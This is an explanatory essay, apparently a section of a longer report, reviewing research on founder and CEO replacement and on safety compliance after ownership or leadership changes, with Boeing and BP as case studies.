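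Most businesses never take venture capital, and the benefits of replacing their founders are less clear. Chen and Thompson (2012), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, studied 4,172 Danish companies that single founders had started in 1999 and 2000. Many were in retail, wholesale or construction, and only 18% were high-tech. The researchers counted a founder as replaced if he or she stopped running the company but still owned it, which was true of 12.8% by 2005. These founders had therefore usually chosen to hand over control.

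Handovers were most common at companies with very low or very high sales. Chen and Thompson explain this as a mismatch between the founder and the business. In the basic version of their model, the two possible profits are

with the founder: √(θq) − θ

with the best-suited hired manager: q/4 − 0.35

where θ is the founder's ability and q is the quality of the business idea. The founder's profit is reduced by θ because that is what he or she could earn in another job, and 0.35 is the cost of the handover.

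A founder with an ability of 1 and an idea of quality 16 makes 3, while a hired manager would make 3.65, so the founder should hand over to someone more able. A founder with an ability of 4 and an idea of quality 4 makes nothing beyond the salary available elsewhere, while a less able and cheaper manager would make 0.65. This founder should also hand over, but because they are too able for the idea. A founder with an ability of 1 and an idea of quality 4 makes 1 and should stay, because the ability and the idea are well matched.

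The companies that replaced their founder had more extreme results. Only 35% of those that did so by 2002 survived to 2004, compared with 74% of the others. But among the survivors, average sales in 2004 were 55% higher at those that had replaced their founder, at 7.6 million kroner compared with 4.9 million.

Part of the gap in survival comes from how Chen and Thompson built their sample. Companies whose founder stayed entered the comparison only if they had lasted through 2002, while companies that replaced their founder remained in it even if they closed almost immediately. If these early closures are left out, the figures are 53% and 74%. The choice also affects the overall verdict. Counting a company that disappeared as having no sales, average sales in 2004 were 26% lower after a handover in the full sample, but 12% higher without the early closures. (Some of the companies that disappeared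 had changed owners rather than failed.)

Chen and Thompson had no instrumental variable, so they could not rule out that some founders left because they saw the company failing. Another possibility is that owners cannot tell how well a new manager suits the business until that person starts work, so replacing a founder could sink some companies and help others grow, depending on the match.

### Companies change less after a founder dies

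Startups seem to become more rigid when they lose a founder. *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, by Minjae Kim and J. Daniel Kim, used founders' premature deaths as a natural experiment, comparing the affected startups with similar ones that kept their founders. The study covered about 33,000 startups, according to *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*, a summary from Rice Business, where Minjae Kim taught. Those that lost a founder were about 24% less likely to change industry or location. If 100 out of 1,000 startups would normally have made such a change, about 76 would do so after a founder's death.

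The effect was stronger in recessions, when a company may most need to change. Knowledge at Wharton reports a reduction of about 50%, which probably refers to founders who died during a downturn. The researchers found no evidence that people other than founders had a meaningful effect on change, so the effect seems to come from losing something particular to founders rather than from the disruption any colleague's death would cause.

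Some founders do resist change. Tim Westergren, a co-founder of the music service Pandora, refused for years to give up its radio format because he wanted listeners to discover lesser-known musicians, even as Spotify let people choose any song. The effect was weaker when founders had long experience in the same industry.

Industry and location are crude measures of change. A startup can overhaul its product testing without changing either, or move to a cheaper building without changing anything else. J. Daniel Kim also contrasts startups with established companies, where a new leader often does bring renewal. The finding is therefore a weaker guide to large companies that still have their founders.

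### Why chosen replacements and deaths give different results

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ewens and Marx studied founders whom investors chose to replace when successors were available. A premature death can also remove a founder whom no sensible board would have replaced, and the company must then find a successor quickly.

Suppose a new leader would raise the chance of a good exit by 30 percentage points at 20 out of 100 startups and lower it by 10 points at the other 80. If investors replace the founder only at the 20 that would benefit, researchers who study those replacements will correctly find a gain of 30 points. Researchers who study founder deaths that occur at random across all 100 will correctly find an average loss of 2 points.

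Evidence from Britain supports this explanation. Wang (2019), in *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance*, studied young firms whose senior managers became more likely to leave because a government policy had improved their opportunities elsewhere. These firms performed worse after the managers left. As with founder deaths, investors did not choose who left.

Whether replacing a founder works also depends on how success is defined. Venture capitalists make most of their money from a few very large successes. Ewens and Marx cite a sample of over 22,000 startups in which 75% ended up worth nothing to their owners and 0.39% were worth $500 million or more. A replacement that makes both failure and very large success more likely could therefore be good for investors and bad for most employees. The Danish companies, which had more closures but larger survivors, show that failure and growth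 can increase together.

Boards may also get more change from a successor they have chosen. Haveman and Khaire cite earlier research in which organizations often changed strategy after a founder left, partly because the successor usually came from outside. An outsider hired to change direction has the board's backing, which a successor who takes over after a death may lack. But Minjae Kim and J. Daniel Kim found that startups were less likely to change after founder departures in general, as well as after deaths. So the board's backing may not be enough to replace a founder's authority.

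### Frozen habits and pressure to grow

If companies change less after losing a founder, they may keep their safety practices, whether good or bad. At Tarn, the week-long overcharging test might continue after the founder leaves because nobody feels entitled to drop it. This protects customers until Tarn adopts a battery chemistry that fails differently and nobody has the authority to insist on a different test. Bad practices could last just as long. If Tarn has stored solvents beside an exit since it had four employees, the founder could have them moved in an afternoon, while managers might argue for months about who should pay for a new storeroom. Tests at a frontier lab could persist in the same way after its founder lost power.

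Investors who choose a successor may create a different danger by valuing growth over caution. Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that venture capitalists use their influence to persuade cautious founders to gamble. A fund can spread its money over many startups, while a founder usually depends on one.

Suppose a careful launch gives Tarn a 50% chance of being worth $40 million and otherwise leaves it worthless, for an average of $20 million. A rushed launch gives it a 5% chance of being worth $600 million, for an average of $30 million. A fund with 100 such startups would prefer the rushed launch, but a founder with only one might well prefer the careful one. Suppose the rushed launch also adds a 1% chance of a fire that costs customers and neighbors $2 billion. Their average loss is $20 million, twice what the owners gain on average by rushing. Tarn could never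 pay for such a fire, so its owners have little financial reason to take the full cost into account.

A successor chosen by the fund might therefore approve a launch that the founder would have delayed. But keeping the founder does not remove the pressure. In Broughman and Wansley's account, investors win founders over partly with private benefits, such as early cash if the company grows, job security if it struggles and a soft landing if it fails. *Risk-Seeking Corporate Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that some venture capitalists say they will never remove a founder. It lists Uber, WeWork and FTX among the companies where investors could not or would not prevent founders' misconduct. Uber's founder, Travis Kalanick, did step down under pressure in 2017, after scandals that included reports of sexual harassment.

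Researchers could test whether replacing founders makes companies safer by repeating Ewens and Marx's comparison but measuring workplace injuries or product recalls as the outcome. They would need a very large sample, because most startups are too small to have many of either.

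## Compliance with safety rules when management or ownership changes

Government agencies keep injury and inspection records for thousands of mines, factories and nursing homes, but studies that use them to measure how a forced dismissal affects safety procedures are very hard to find. The closest evidence comes from workplaces that changed owner, manager or both, and most of it does not show whether anyone was fired. These studies count violations, injuries and deaths, but their results apply to dismissals at best by analogy.

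There is also evidence that safety failures lead to changes in leadership. *CEO turnover after product-harm crises* reports that companies were more likely to replace their chief executive after recalling a dangerous product, especially when the recall was proactive and offered customers extensive remedies. Selection bias is likely here too, because the repairs that follow a recall may make the next leader look safer.

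### Coal mines under publicly traded companies

The most detailed evidence comes from American coal mines. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) examines mines that moved from private ownership to ownership by a company whose shares trade on the stock market. This happened either when a publicly traded company bought the mine or when the mine's private owner first sold shares to the public. The paper tracks changes in ownership, not leadership, and the same managers may well have stayed after a share sale.

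The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) must inspect every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. For each violation, the inspector judges how likely it is to cause an accident. Gilje and Wittry counted violations from 1993 to 2018 and deaths from 1985 to 2018, and compared the same mines under private and public ownership. They adjusted for output, hours worked and number of employees, and for lasting differences between owners.

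| What the researchers counted | Estimated change under public ownership |
|---|---|
| All violations | +26% (not significant) |
| Violations unlikely to cause an accident | +57% |
| Violations reasonably likely to cause one | +20% (not significant) |
| Violations highly likely to cause one | −2% (not significant) |
| Deaths per mine per year | +0.097 |

The average mine had 0.022 deaths a year, or one every 45 years. An increase of 0.097 is roughly one extra death per mine every ten years. The increase was smaller (0.059) but still significant when the researchers left out accidents that killed more than one miner.

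A violation that is unlikely to cause an accident can still be serious. A blocked escape route, for example, may hurt nobody for years and then lead to several deaths in a fire. Gilje and Wittry found that public and private owners differed most on violations with the most severe likely outcomes. The 57% rise therefore looks like an increase in the risk of rare, severe accidents rather than in minor breaches.

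Miners also produced about 13% more coal per hour under public ownership, and violations rose only at the mines with the largest long-term gains in productivity. The researchers value the extra coal at about $3.2 million a year for an average mine. They compare this with the drop in the owner's market value after a fatal accident, which averages $31.6 million, or $3.1 million a year at 0.097 deaths a year. They suggest that companies accept more danger as long as it is profitable. The calculation is rough because it treats all the revenue from the extra coal as profit and leaves out the losses to the miners' families.

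The increases in violations and productivity came in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry argue that shareholders can't easily tell bad luck from bad management in such years, so managers who fear for their jobs push for more output. If they are right, the threat of dismissal can weaken compliance before anyone is dismissed. But they did not measure dismissals at these companies, and falling prices could also lead a company to cut its safety budget because it has less money.

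Violations and deaths did not rise significantly in the two years before the change, which counts against the possibility that publicly traded companies chose mines that were already becoming more dangerous. The estimate for deaths still depends on rare events, and only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever publicly traded. The sample also leaves out the 2010 Upper Big Branch disaster, which killed 29 miners, because MSHA listed that mine as a joint venture.

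### Mines that changed hands

WKU Public Radio's *Mines That Change Owners Have Worse Safety Record, Audit Finds* (2019) reported a simple comparison from an audit by the US Labor Department's inspector general, which covered coal and other mines from 2000 to 2017. Mines that changed hands averaged 134 safety violations, compared with 43 at mines that did not.

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's audit *MSHA Did Not Evaluate Whether Civil Monetary Penalties Effectively Deterred Unsafe Mine Operations* (2019) was mainly about fines, but it also found violations at 46% of the 22,526 mines that changed ownership and 26% of the 63,895 that did not. Severe accidents, meaning those that caused death or permanent injury, occurred at 5% of the mines that changed ownership and 1% of those that did not.

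The auditors did not compare violations before and after each sale, or allow for how long each mine was open. A mine that operates for longer has more time both to collect violations and to change hands. For example, suppose 100 mines stay open for two years and another 100 for 18, each with ten violations a year and a 5% chance of being sold in any year. About 10 of the short-lived mines and 60 of the long-lived ones will change hands. Even if sales have no effect on safety, the mines that were sold will average 158 violations, and the others 69.

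Owners of mines with bad records also had a reason to sell, because unpaid fines normally stayed with the seller and MSHA could no longer threaten to close the mine to collect them. For both reasons, the gap between 134 and 43 is very weak evidence that a sale makes a mine more dangerous.

The audit found that MSHA did not consider an operator's safety record or unpaid fines before letting it take over a mine. One operator that owed $34,000, and had paid nothing since July 2015, started work at a new mine in May 2017. The inspector general recommended checking operators first, but MSHA replied that it lacked the legal authority. Paying fines also did not seem to change behavior much. Among operators with severe violations, 73% of those that paid their fines had such violations repeatedly, compared with 77% of those that did not pay.

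### Private equity buyouts

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injuries fell after private equity buyouts, although critics often expect the new owners to cut corners. In these buyouts, an investment firm buys a whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and hopes to sell it later at a profit. The study covered buyouts of publicly traded US companies between 1997 and 2007, and compared 395 workplaces owned by these companies with workplaces of similar size in the same industries.

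Injury rates fell by 11% to 15% relative to the comparison group from the four years before a buyout to the four years after it. At an average-sized workplace of 448 employees, this is three to five fewer injuries a year. The fall began in the second year, which is about what one would expect if new owners need time to change how people work.

Inspection results suggest that the improvement was real, and not just a result of new owners discouraging workers from reporting injuries. In unannounced inspections, the chance of finding a serious violation fell by 22% to 29%. Job cuts do not seem to explain the improvement either, because employment fell by about 13%, but mostly at workplaces that were already relatively safe.

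Cohn and colleagues also checked whether each company had replaced its chief executive after the buyout, so theirs is one of the few studies to combine a new owner, a new leader and injury records. If anything, injury rates fell less where the chief executive changed. Replacing the board's chair or adding directors made no detectable difference. These results suggest that a new leader was not the main reason for the drop in injury rates. They don't show that replacing a leader is bad for safety, because buyers may replace chief executives mainly at the companies with the worst problems.

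In interviews, executives gave other reasons, including closer monitoring and a return to the company's main business. At the retailer Garden Ridge Pottery, a partner from the buyout firm worked hourly jobs to learn how the company ran. Executives have an interest in describing their own buyouts favorably, but their accounts fit the timing of the fall in injuries.

### Nursing homes and hospitals

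Nursing homes change managers so often that researchers can study turnover without waiting for a crisis. In *Administrator Turnover and Quality of Care in Nursing Homes*, Castle (2001) found that the administrators who run the homes turned over at an average rate of 43% a year at 420 facilities. Castle compared turnover with five measures of the quality of care, separately for chain and non-chain homes.

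In a later study with the same title, Geletta and Sparks (2013) collected monthly data from 151 Iowa nursing homes for two years. I Advance Senior Care's *Administrator turnover affects quality* reports that homes with high administrator turnover also had more deficiencies, the official term for breaches of care standards. The researchers concluded that administrators have a "tremendous impact" on care, but the correlation doesn't establish this, because a badly run home may both break more rules and drive its administrators away.

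RevCycleIntelligence's *High Nursing Home Staff Turnover Yields Poorer Care Quality* describes a newer study with better records, daily payroll data for 13,826 homes from 2017 to 2019. The researchers measured turnover as the share of hours worked by people hired within the past 90 days, which averaged 15.0% for nursing staff and 11.6% for administrators. This is a sensible measure for safety because it shows how much of the work newcomers do at any moment.

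The effect of a manager's departure may depend more on the manager's job than on their seniority. *Associations between nursing home leadership turnover and resident satisfaction* (Kwon and Bowblis, 2026) compares turnover among administrators with turnover among directors of nursing, who supervise daily care, at 752 Ohio nursing homes. It uses resident interviews from 2017 and counts how many people held each job over three years, so its figures combine firings with resignations.

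Homes that had changed their director of nursing at least twice scored 1.1 points lower out of 100 for overall satisfaction and 1.8 points lower for residents' views of their caregivers. A single change made no significant difference. Changes of administrator were not significantly linked to overall satisfaction, and homes with more of these changes scored slightly higher on two of the seven specific topics. The differences are small, and residents can be satisfied with a home that neglects its fire doors. Kwon and Bowblis note that earlier studies did link administrator turnover to more deficiencies and lower official ratings. Paperwork and building standards may depend more on the administrator, while residents mostly notice the nursing.

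High turnover can also result from how leaders treat safety. Williams, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Can Better Leadership Reduce Nursing Home Staff Turnover?*, surveyed 495 homes in California, Ohio and Massachusetts. Nurse turnover was about 10% lower where leaders showed more commitment to workers' safety and health. The study did not cover changes of leader, but it suggests that homes that keep their staff may already have had more careful managers.

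*The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, by Janke, Propper and Sadun, studied the chief executives of public hospitals in England's National Health Service. Differences in pay suggested that hospitals considered some chief executives better than others, but the paper found little evidence that individual chief executives affected resources, daily operations or patients' results. It therefore questioned whether changing the leader is an effective way to improve a public service. The result may not hold for private companies, whose chief executives usually have more freedom to change budgets and staff.

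### What auditors do when the leader changes

Financial controls are a useful comparison because they are also written procedures that people can skip under pressure. A company may require two signatures for a large payment, much as a mine requires a methane check. Each year an outside auditor examines the accounts that depend on these controls.

Bills, Lisic and Seidel (2017) found in *Do CEO Succession and Succession Planning Affect Stakeholders' Perceptions of Financial Reporting Risk?* that auditors charged a company more when it had a new chief executive it had not groomed as a successor. The increase faded as the new chief executive stayed longer. The researchers found no sign that audit quality fell under new chief executives.

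The higher fees could pay for extra checks, which may partly explain why audit quality did not suffer, or they could compensate auditors for the risk of working with an unfamiliar leader. In either case, the fees reflect auditors' fears and don't measure whether employees followed the controls less carefully.

Auditors can respond to a new leader at once, but MSHA's minimum number of inspections stays the same when a mine changes owners. A regulator could do as auditors do by adding an inspection in the first few months after a new owner or chief executive arrives. Evidence from buyouts suggests adding another in the second year, when changes in how people work begin to affect the injury rate.

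### Why the results differ

| Source | What changed | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilje and Wittry | Owner | Violations and deaths at coal mines | More deaths, and more violations of the kind unlikely to cause an accident |
| Department of Labor Office of Inspector General | Owner | Mines with violations or severe accidents | More among mines that changed hands, but no before-and-after comparison |
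| Cohn and colleagues | Owner, and sometimes the leader | Injuries and violations | Fewer of both |
| Geletta and Sparks | Administrator | Deficiencies at nursing homes | More where turnover was high |
| Kwon and Bowblis | Administrator or director of nursing | Residents' satisfaction | Lower after repeated changes of nursing director |
| Janke, Propper and Sadun | Hospital chief executive | Resources, operations and patients' results | Little effect |
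| Bills and colleagues | Chief executive | Audit fees and quality | Higher fees for a time, no fall in quality |

Pressure from shareholders for quick results could reconcile the findings on mines and buyouts. Mines became more dangerous when they joined publicly traded companies, and workplaces became safer when a buyout took their company off the stock market. Consistent with this explanation, injuries fell more after buyouts of companies that many analysts had followed, or whose large investors traded often. Cohn and colleagues found no such fall after buyouts of companies that were already private, although that sample was small. If this explanation is right, a new owner's goals and timeline affect safety more than the change of ownership itself.

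Debt probably makes workplaces less safe. Injury rates fell less after buyouts that added more debt, though this result was only borderline statistically significant. Earlier research by Cohn and Wardlaw also found higher injury rates at publicly traded companies with more debt. A company can more easily delay replacing a machine guard than making a loan payment. The average buyout seems to have improved safety despite the debt, but a buyer that borrows as much and changes little else could make a plant more dangerous.

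The buyer's plans also affect how long a manager has to show results. A former executive at the buyout firm Welsh, Carson, Anderson & Stowe told Cohn and colleagues that buyers sometimes expected earnings to fall for two years while they invested in the company. Companies whose injury rates fell more were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for the buyer to sell. A chief executive hired after a dismissal to raise profits by the end of the year lacks both that time and that incentive to invest in safety. This is an inference, since none of these studies recorded what boards told new leaders to do.

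Gilje and Wittry found that when MSHA closed or moved a local office and a mine's inspectors ended up at least 60 miles farther away, violations rose if the mine belonged to a publicly traded company, but not if it was privately owned. Inspectors recorded this increase despite the longer drive, so the true increase may have been larger. The researchers suspect that private owners who live near their mines look after their workers whether or not an inspector is close by.

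Violation counts are reliable only if the inspections behind them are. A later audit, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023), found that MSHA had not completed all of its mandatory inspections or reported them accurately. Mining Connection reports that MSHA left 176 mines uninspected for at least two years in a row after it changed its rules for mines that inspectors could not initially enter. Mines that go uninspected have no recent violations on record. Dividing violations by the number of inspections helps, and Gilje and Wittry got similar results when they did this, but the adjustment doesn't work for mines with no inspections.

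### How injuries can fall while the risk of disaster rises

The type of hazard may be the most important difference. Cohn and colleagues list the causes of US workplace injuries in 2014 that led to at least one missed day of work. Contact with objects caused 31.4% of these injuries, falls on the same level caused 21.7%, and fires and explosions caused 0.1%. An overall injury rate therefore mostly measures bumps, falls and strained backs.

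For example, an industry might have 1,000 such injuries a year, one of them from a fire or explosion. New owners clear the walkways and buy lifting equipment, and the other 999 injuries fall by 11%, to 889. They also cut spending on pressure tests, and injuries from fires and explosions rise from one to three. The total is now 892, so the industry can truthfully report that injuries have fallen by almost 11%, although those from fires and explosions have tripled.

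The two kinds of hazard often need different precautions. After a forklift collision killed an employee, the aluminum company Alcoa set a speed limit of 4 miles an hour for forklifts on its production floors. That should prevent many injuries, but it doesn't make a corroded pressure vessel any safer. Workers also see a cluttered walkway every day, while only the person who keeps the testing schedule can see that a valve test is overdue.

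Some causes raise the risk of both injuries and disasters. Tired or hurried workers trip more often and skip more checks. A drop in injuries is therefore mildly reassuring about disasters if it happened because managers eased the workload, but not if it happened because of better flooring.

The mine data are consistent with this divergence. Under public ownership, deaths rose but the number of injuries did not change significantly, though the injury estimate is too imprecise to show that they stayed level. A director who watched only the injury count would have had no clear warning, even as violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by more than half.

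Injury counts can also fall because people stop reporting. Claims Journal (2014) describes another inspector general audit, which found that MSHA needed better information on how often mine operators failed to report injuries. Most citations carried an average penalty of about $100. A successor whose bonus depends on the injury rate could gain far more by discouraging reports.

A long period without a disaster doesn't prove much either, even across many plants. If each of 100 chemical plants has a 0.3% chance of an explosion each year, there is a 74% chance that none of them will explode in a given year. It would take about 1,000 plant-years without an explosion, or ten years at all 100 plants, to be 95% confident that the yearly risk per plant is below 0.3%.

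Anyone judging a new leader's safety record therefore needs to know which hazards it covers. The table compares two possible successors to Maria Voss at Halden Chemicals, a fictional company, each after one year in the job. In Voss's last year, Halden had 20 injuries and four overdue tests of the valves that stop its reactors from bursting.

| | Voss's last year | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---|---|---|
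| Recorded injuries | 20 | 17 | 22 |
| Overdue valve tests | 4 | 19 | 1 |

When a plant averages 20 injuries a year, the count typically varies by four or five through luck alone, so the difference between 17 and 22 injuries gives a board very little reason to prefer successor A. The difference between 19 overdue tests and one is much less likely to be luck, because managers decide when the tests take place.

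## Dismissals after accidents at Boeing, BP and the Millstone nuclear plant

Boards often replace a chief executive after a disaster, partly in the hope of repairing the safety culture. The aircraft maker Boeing, the oil company BP and the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut all replaced senior leaders after serious safety failures, which official investigators examined in detail. Boeing and BP each had another major accident under the next chief executive. Millstone, where the failure had not hurt anyone, restarted two of its three reactors after its regulator made the owner show that staff could raise concerns safely. Any conclusion about dismissals in general is an inference from these three cases.

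### Scapegoats and fresh starts

According to the scapegoat hypothesis, a dismissal satisfies outsiders while the causes of the accident remain. Customers, regulators and newspapers want someone to answer for the deaths, and a board can remove a chief executive in an afternoon. Retraining thousands of mechanics takes years, and hardly anyone outside the company notices. Once the outsiders are satisfied, the board may feel less pressure to pay for the slower work. (Clayton and colleagues tested a narrower version of this hypothesis with share prices.)

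Suppose a reactor leaks at the fictional Halden Chemicals because the valve-testing procedure is so confusing that crews skip it. If the board dismisses the company's leader, Maria Voss, that won't by itself make the procedure any clearer.

The opposing view is that staff will not speak up until the leader changes. Employees who have seen a leader punish a colleague for a warning have good reason to stay silent, and they are unlikely to believe that leader's promises. A new leader can also admit past mistakes more easily because someone else made them. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) when it investigated BP, argued that safety culture is created at the top, as EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007) reports.

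If the dismissal only provided a scapegoat, inspectors should find the old faults under the new leader, but if it gave the organization a fresh start, they should find staff more willing to report hazards.

### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

One Boeing 737 MAX airliner crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software relied on a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Regulators around the world grounded the model, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not let it fly again until November 2020.

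On December 23, 2019, Boeing (2019) announced that Dennis Muilenburg had resigned as chief executive and director with immediate effect, and that the finance chief would fill in briefly. An immediate departure and a temporary replacement are typical signs of a firing. A person familiar with the events told the Bloomberg reporters Johnsson and Clough that the directors had decided to remove Muilenburg during a conference call the day before.

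The board said it needed a new leader to restore confidence and repair relationships with regulators and customers. The scapegoat hypothesis predicts such a statement, but a board that sincerely wanted reform might say the same after losing its regulator's trust. The choice of successor is stronger evidence for the hypothesis, because David Calhoun, the board's chairman and a director since 2009, had helped to oversee the leader he replaced.

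Boeing had also begun some of its most important reforms before Muilenburg left. The best record of them is the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, published in February 2024 by an expert panel that Congress told the FAA to set up. Between April and August 2019, a committee of directors reviewed how Boeing designed its planes. The board then created a permanent safety committee, and Boeing decided that all its engineers would report to the chief engineer instead of to the managers of individual businesses. That year Boeing also opened Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports.

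Under Calhoun, Boeing added a chief aerospace safety officer, an ombudsperson for the employees who check designs and aircraft on the FAA's behalf, and rules for taking back bonuses from executives who compromised safety. It also completed the first version of a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards before they cause an accident. Boeing had told the FAA in 2009 that it expected the benefits of such a system to be small, and had promised one in 2015 under a legal settlement.

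It is hard to credit the dismissal with the reforms at Boeing, because the crashes, the grounding and pressure from Congress could have produced most of them whoever was in charge.

### What the expert panel found

The panel began work in March 2023, more than three years after Muilenburg's removal. It read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, used seven surveys and conducted more than 250 interviews at six of the company's locations. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and made 53 recommendations.

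Many employees did not trust Speak Up, Boeing's reporting program, to keep them anonymous. They preferred to tell their own manager, but managers did not consistently enter these reports in the safety system, so Boeing could lose track of them. A manager could also investigate a complaint from within their own chain of command while deciding the pay and promotion of the people involved. Employees often did not hear what came of their reports.

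Boeing's slogan for the new culture was "Seek, Speak & Listen." The panel saw plenty of attention to speaking but little or none to seeking or listening. It also calculated that product safety determined only about 4% of executives' annual bonuses for 2022.

The panel found that Boeing had made some progress by reorganizing the unit of more than 1,000 people who act for the FAA, which left managers fewer opportunities to interfere with them or retaliate against them. But managers could still punish them through pay, or by ranking them higher on the list for temporary layoffs. Experienced staff had also left or retired during the pandemic, and those who remained had less time to train others.

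These findings count against the idea that a new leader quickly makes people feel free to speak. Distrust may have been worse in 2018, but no similar panel interviewed Boeing's staff before Muilenburg left, so the findings don't show whether the culture improved.

### The missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX as the plane climbed away from Portland, Oregon. None of the 177 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, identified the cause in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025).

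In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug to reach some faulty rivets, removing four bolts that stopped it from sliding upward. Boeing's rules required them to create a removal record, which would have triggered an inspection once the bolts were back, but nobody did. Someone closed the plug the next day without the bolts, no inspector checked it, and over later flights it moved upward until it came off.

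The rule that workers had failed to follow was long and hard to use. Boeing had a record of trouble with it going back at least ten years, under three successive chief executives, Jim McNerney, Muilenburg and Calhoun. The FAA had accepted Boeing's corrections, but they had not worked. The strongest evidence for the scapegoat hypothesis in the Boeing case is that a known fault survived two changes of chief executive.

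Boeing's senior leaders already knew about problems with the rule and the related training. Boeing was reviewing both under its new safety system when the aircraft was in production, but had not finished. NTSB chair Homendy said in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the In-Flight Separation* that internal audits and employees' Speak Up reports had also identified problems before the accident. Boeing had been slow to act on problems that at least some of its staff had reported.

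The investigators could not reach a conclusion about the safety culture as a whole. Some production workers told them they were comfortable raising concerns, while others feared being marked as troublemakers. None could explain what a safety management system was. The NTSB planned to survey Boeing's staff in October 2024, but a seven-week strike began about two weeks before the survey was due to start. By the time the strike ended, the NTSB thought the answers would no longer reflect conditions in September 2023, and it dropped the survey. Instead, it recommended that the FAA appoint an independent panel to review the culture.

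### Boeing under a third chief executive

Calhoun announced in March 2024 that he would step down. His exit is harder to classify than Muilenburg's, because he presented it as his own decision and stayed until the board had found a successor. Many researchers would still count it as forced, because it followed a serious accident and a criminal investigation. Kelly Ortberg, a retired aerospace executive from outside Boeing, took over in August 2024.

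The following month, the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations and said the agency was tracking each one. The FAA had also capped 737 MAX production after the blowout. Boeing and the FAA agreed on six warning signs to watch, including how many hours of repairs each plane needs and how much work is unfinished when it leaves the factory. Like overdue valve tests, these can get worse long before an accident.

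Most of the news from 2026 concerns production. Boeing has been trying to stabilize 737 output at 47 planes a month, which Ortberg said was taking longer than expected because of slow wing production (Airways, *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*). In November, Boeing cleared a regulatory hurdle for a new 737 assembly line, but it must complete an FAA audit before it can deliver planes built there (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*). Canada's regulator expects to approve the largest model, the 737 MAX 10, within weeks (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*).

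Ortberg told Aviation Week that he believes the cultural turnaround is gaining momentum (*Why Boeing's CEO Sees The Next Narrowbody 'Moving To The Right'*). Homendy praised his leadership on safety in 2025 but said more could and should be done. Neither opinion replaces the independent review that the NTSB recommended.

Boeing's commercial division said in November 2026 that it would cut 5% of its workforce. The next day, the company's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, said managers should stay close to the factory floor because difficult information usually surfaces there before it appears in any report, according to Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026). The NTSB found that workforce turnover was one of the weaknesses behind the missing bolts, so which workers leave could matter as much as anything Ortberg says about culture.

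### BP and the Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid flowed out of a vent stack and formed a vapor cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Official investigators blamed poor equipment, tired operators, years of budget cuts and a weak safety culture.

Consultants who had studied BP's refinery wrote that the rapid turnover of senior leaders seemed to have had "a particularly strong effect at Texas City," according to the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). BP's decentralized structure made the problem worse because it gave each refinery's manager much freedom but few clear duties for preventing explosions.

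A refinery must carry out a written safety review, known as management of change, before it changes a pipe or a chemical. Good practice is to do the same before replacing key managers, cutting budgets or reorganizing departments. US law did not require this, and BP generally did not do it. In one US survey, only 44% of chemical companies covered organizational change in such reviews. The CSB concluded that the explosion would have been less likely if BP had reviewed the safety effects of changes to its personnel, policies and organization. The same reasoning would apply to a board about to dismiss a chief executive.

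Texas City's injury rate had reassured BP's managers because it was only a third of the industry average, even though several workers had died there the year before. An independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined all five of BP's American refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

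The panel also found large differences in culture between refineries with the same chief executive. Staff at Cherry Point, in Washington State, worked in an open and trusting environment, while those at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting did not. Plant managers therefore probably have a good deal of influence over culture, and replacing the chief executive is an imprecise way to change it at any one plant. High turnover among these managers appeared to have weakened leadership on major hazards.

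### Browne's exit and Hayward's pledge

John Browne had run BP since 1995. In January 2007, days before the Baker panel reported, BP announced that he would retire that July, 17 months earlier than planned, according to Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions At BP's U.S. Refineries*. The panel sharply criticized his leadership on safety. Foley (2007), in *Browne leadership lambasted over Texas safety lapses*, and the journalist Uchenna Izundu both noted that Browne denied his early retirement was connected to the panel's report.

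John Browne resigned as BP's chief executive on May 1, 2007, over a personal court case. He had tried to stop a newspaper from publishing a former partner's account of their relationship, and had lied to the court about how they met. BP is therefore a poor test of what happens when a board fires a leader over safety, although investors and staff may well have connected his exit with the Texas City refinery explosion.

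His successor, Tony Hayward, had run BP's exploration and production business. He promised to focus "like a laser" on safe and reliable operations. According to CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007), BP agreed to carry out the Baker panel's recommendations, including one for an independent monitor who would report to its board for five years. BP appointed Duane Wilson, a former member of the panel, to the role. As at Boeing, part of the response had begun under the old leader, and the panel had already noticed a more visible commitment to safety from BP's executives.

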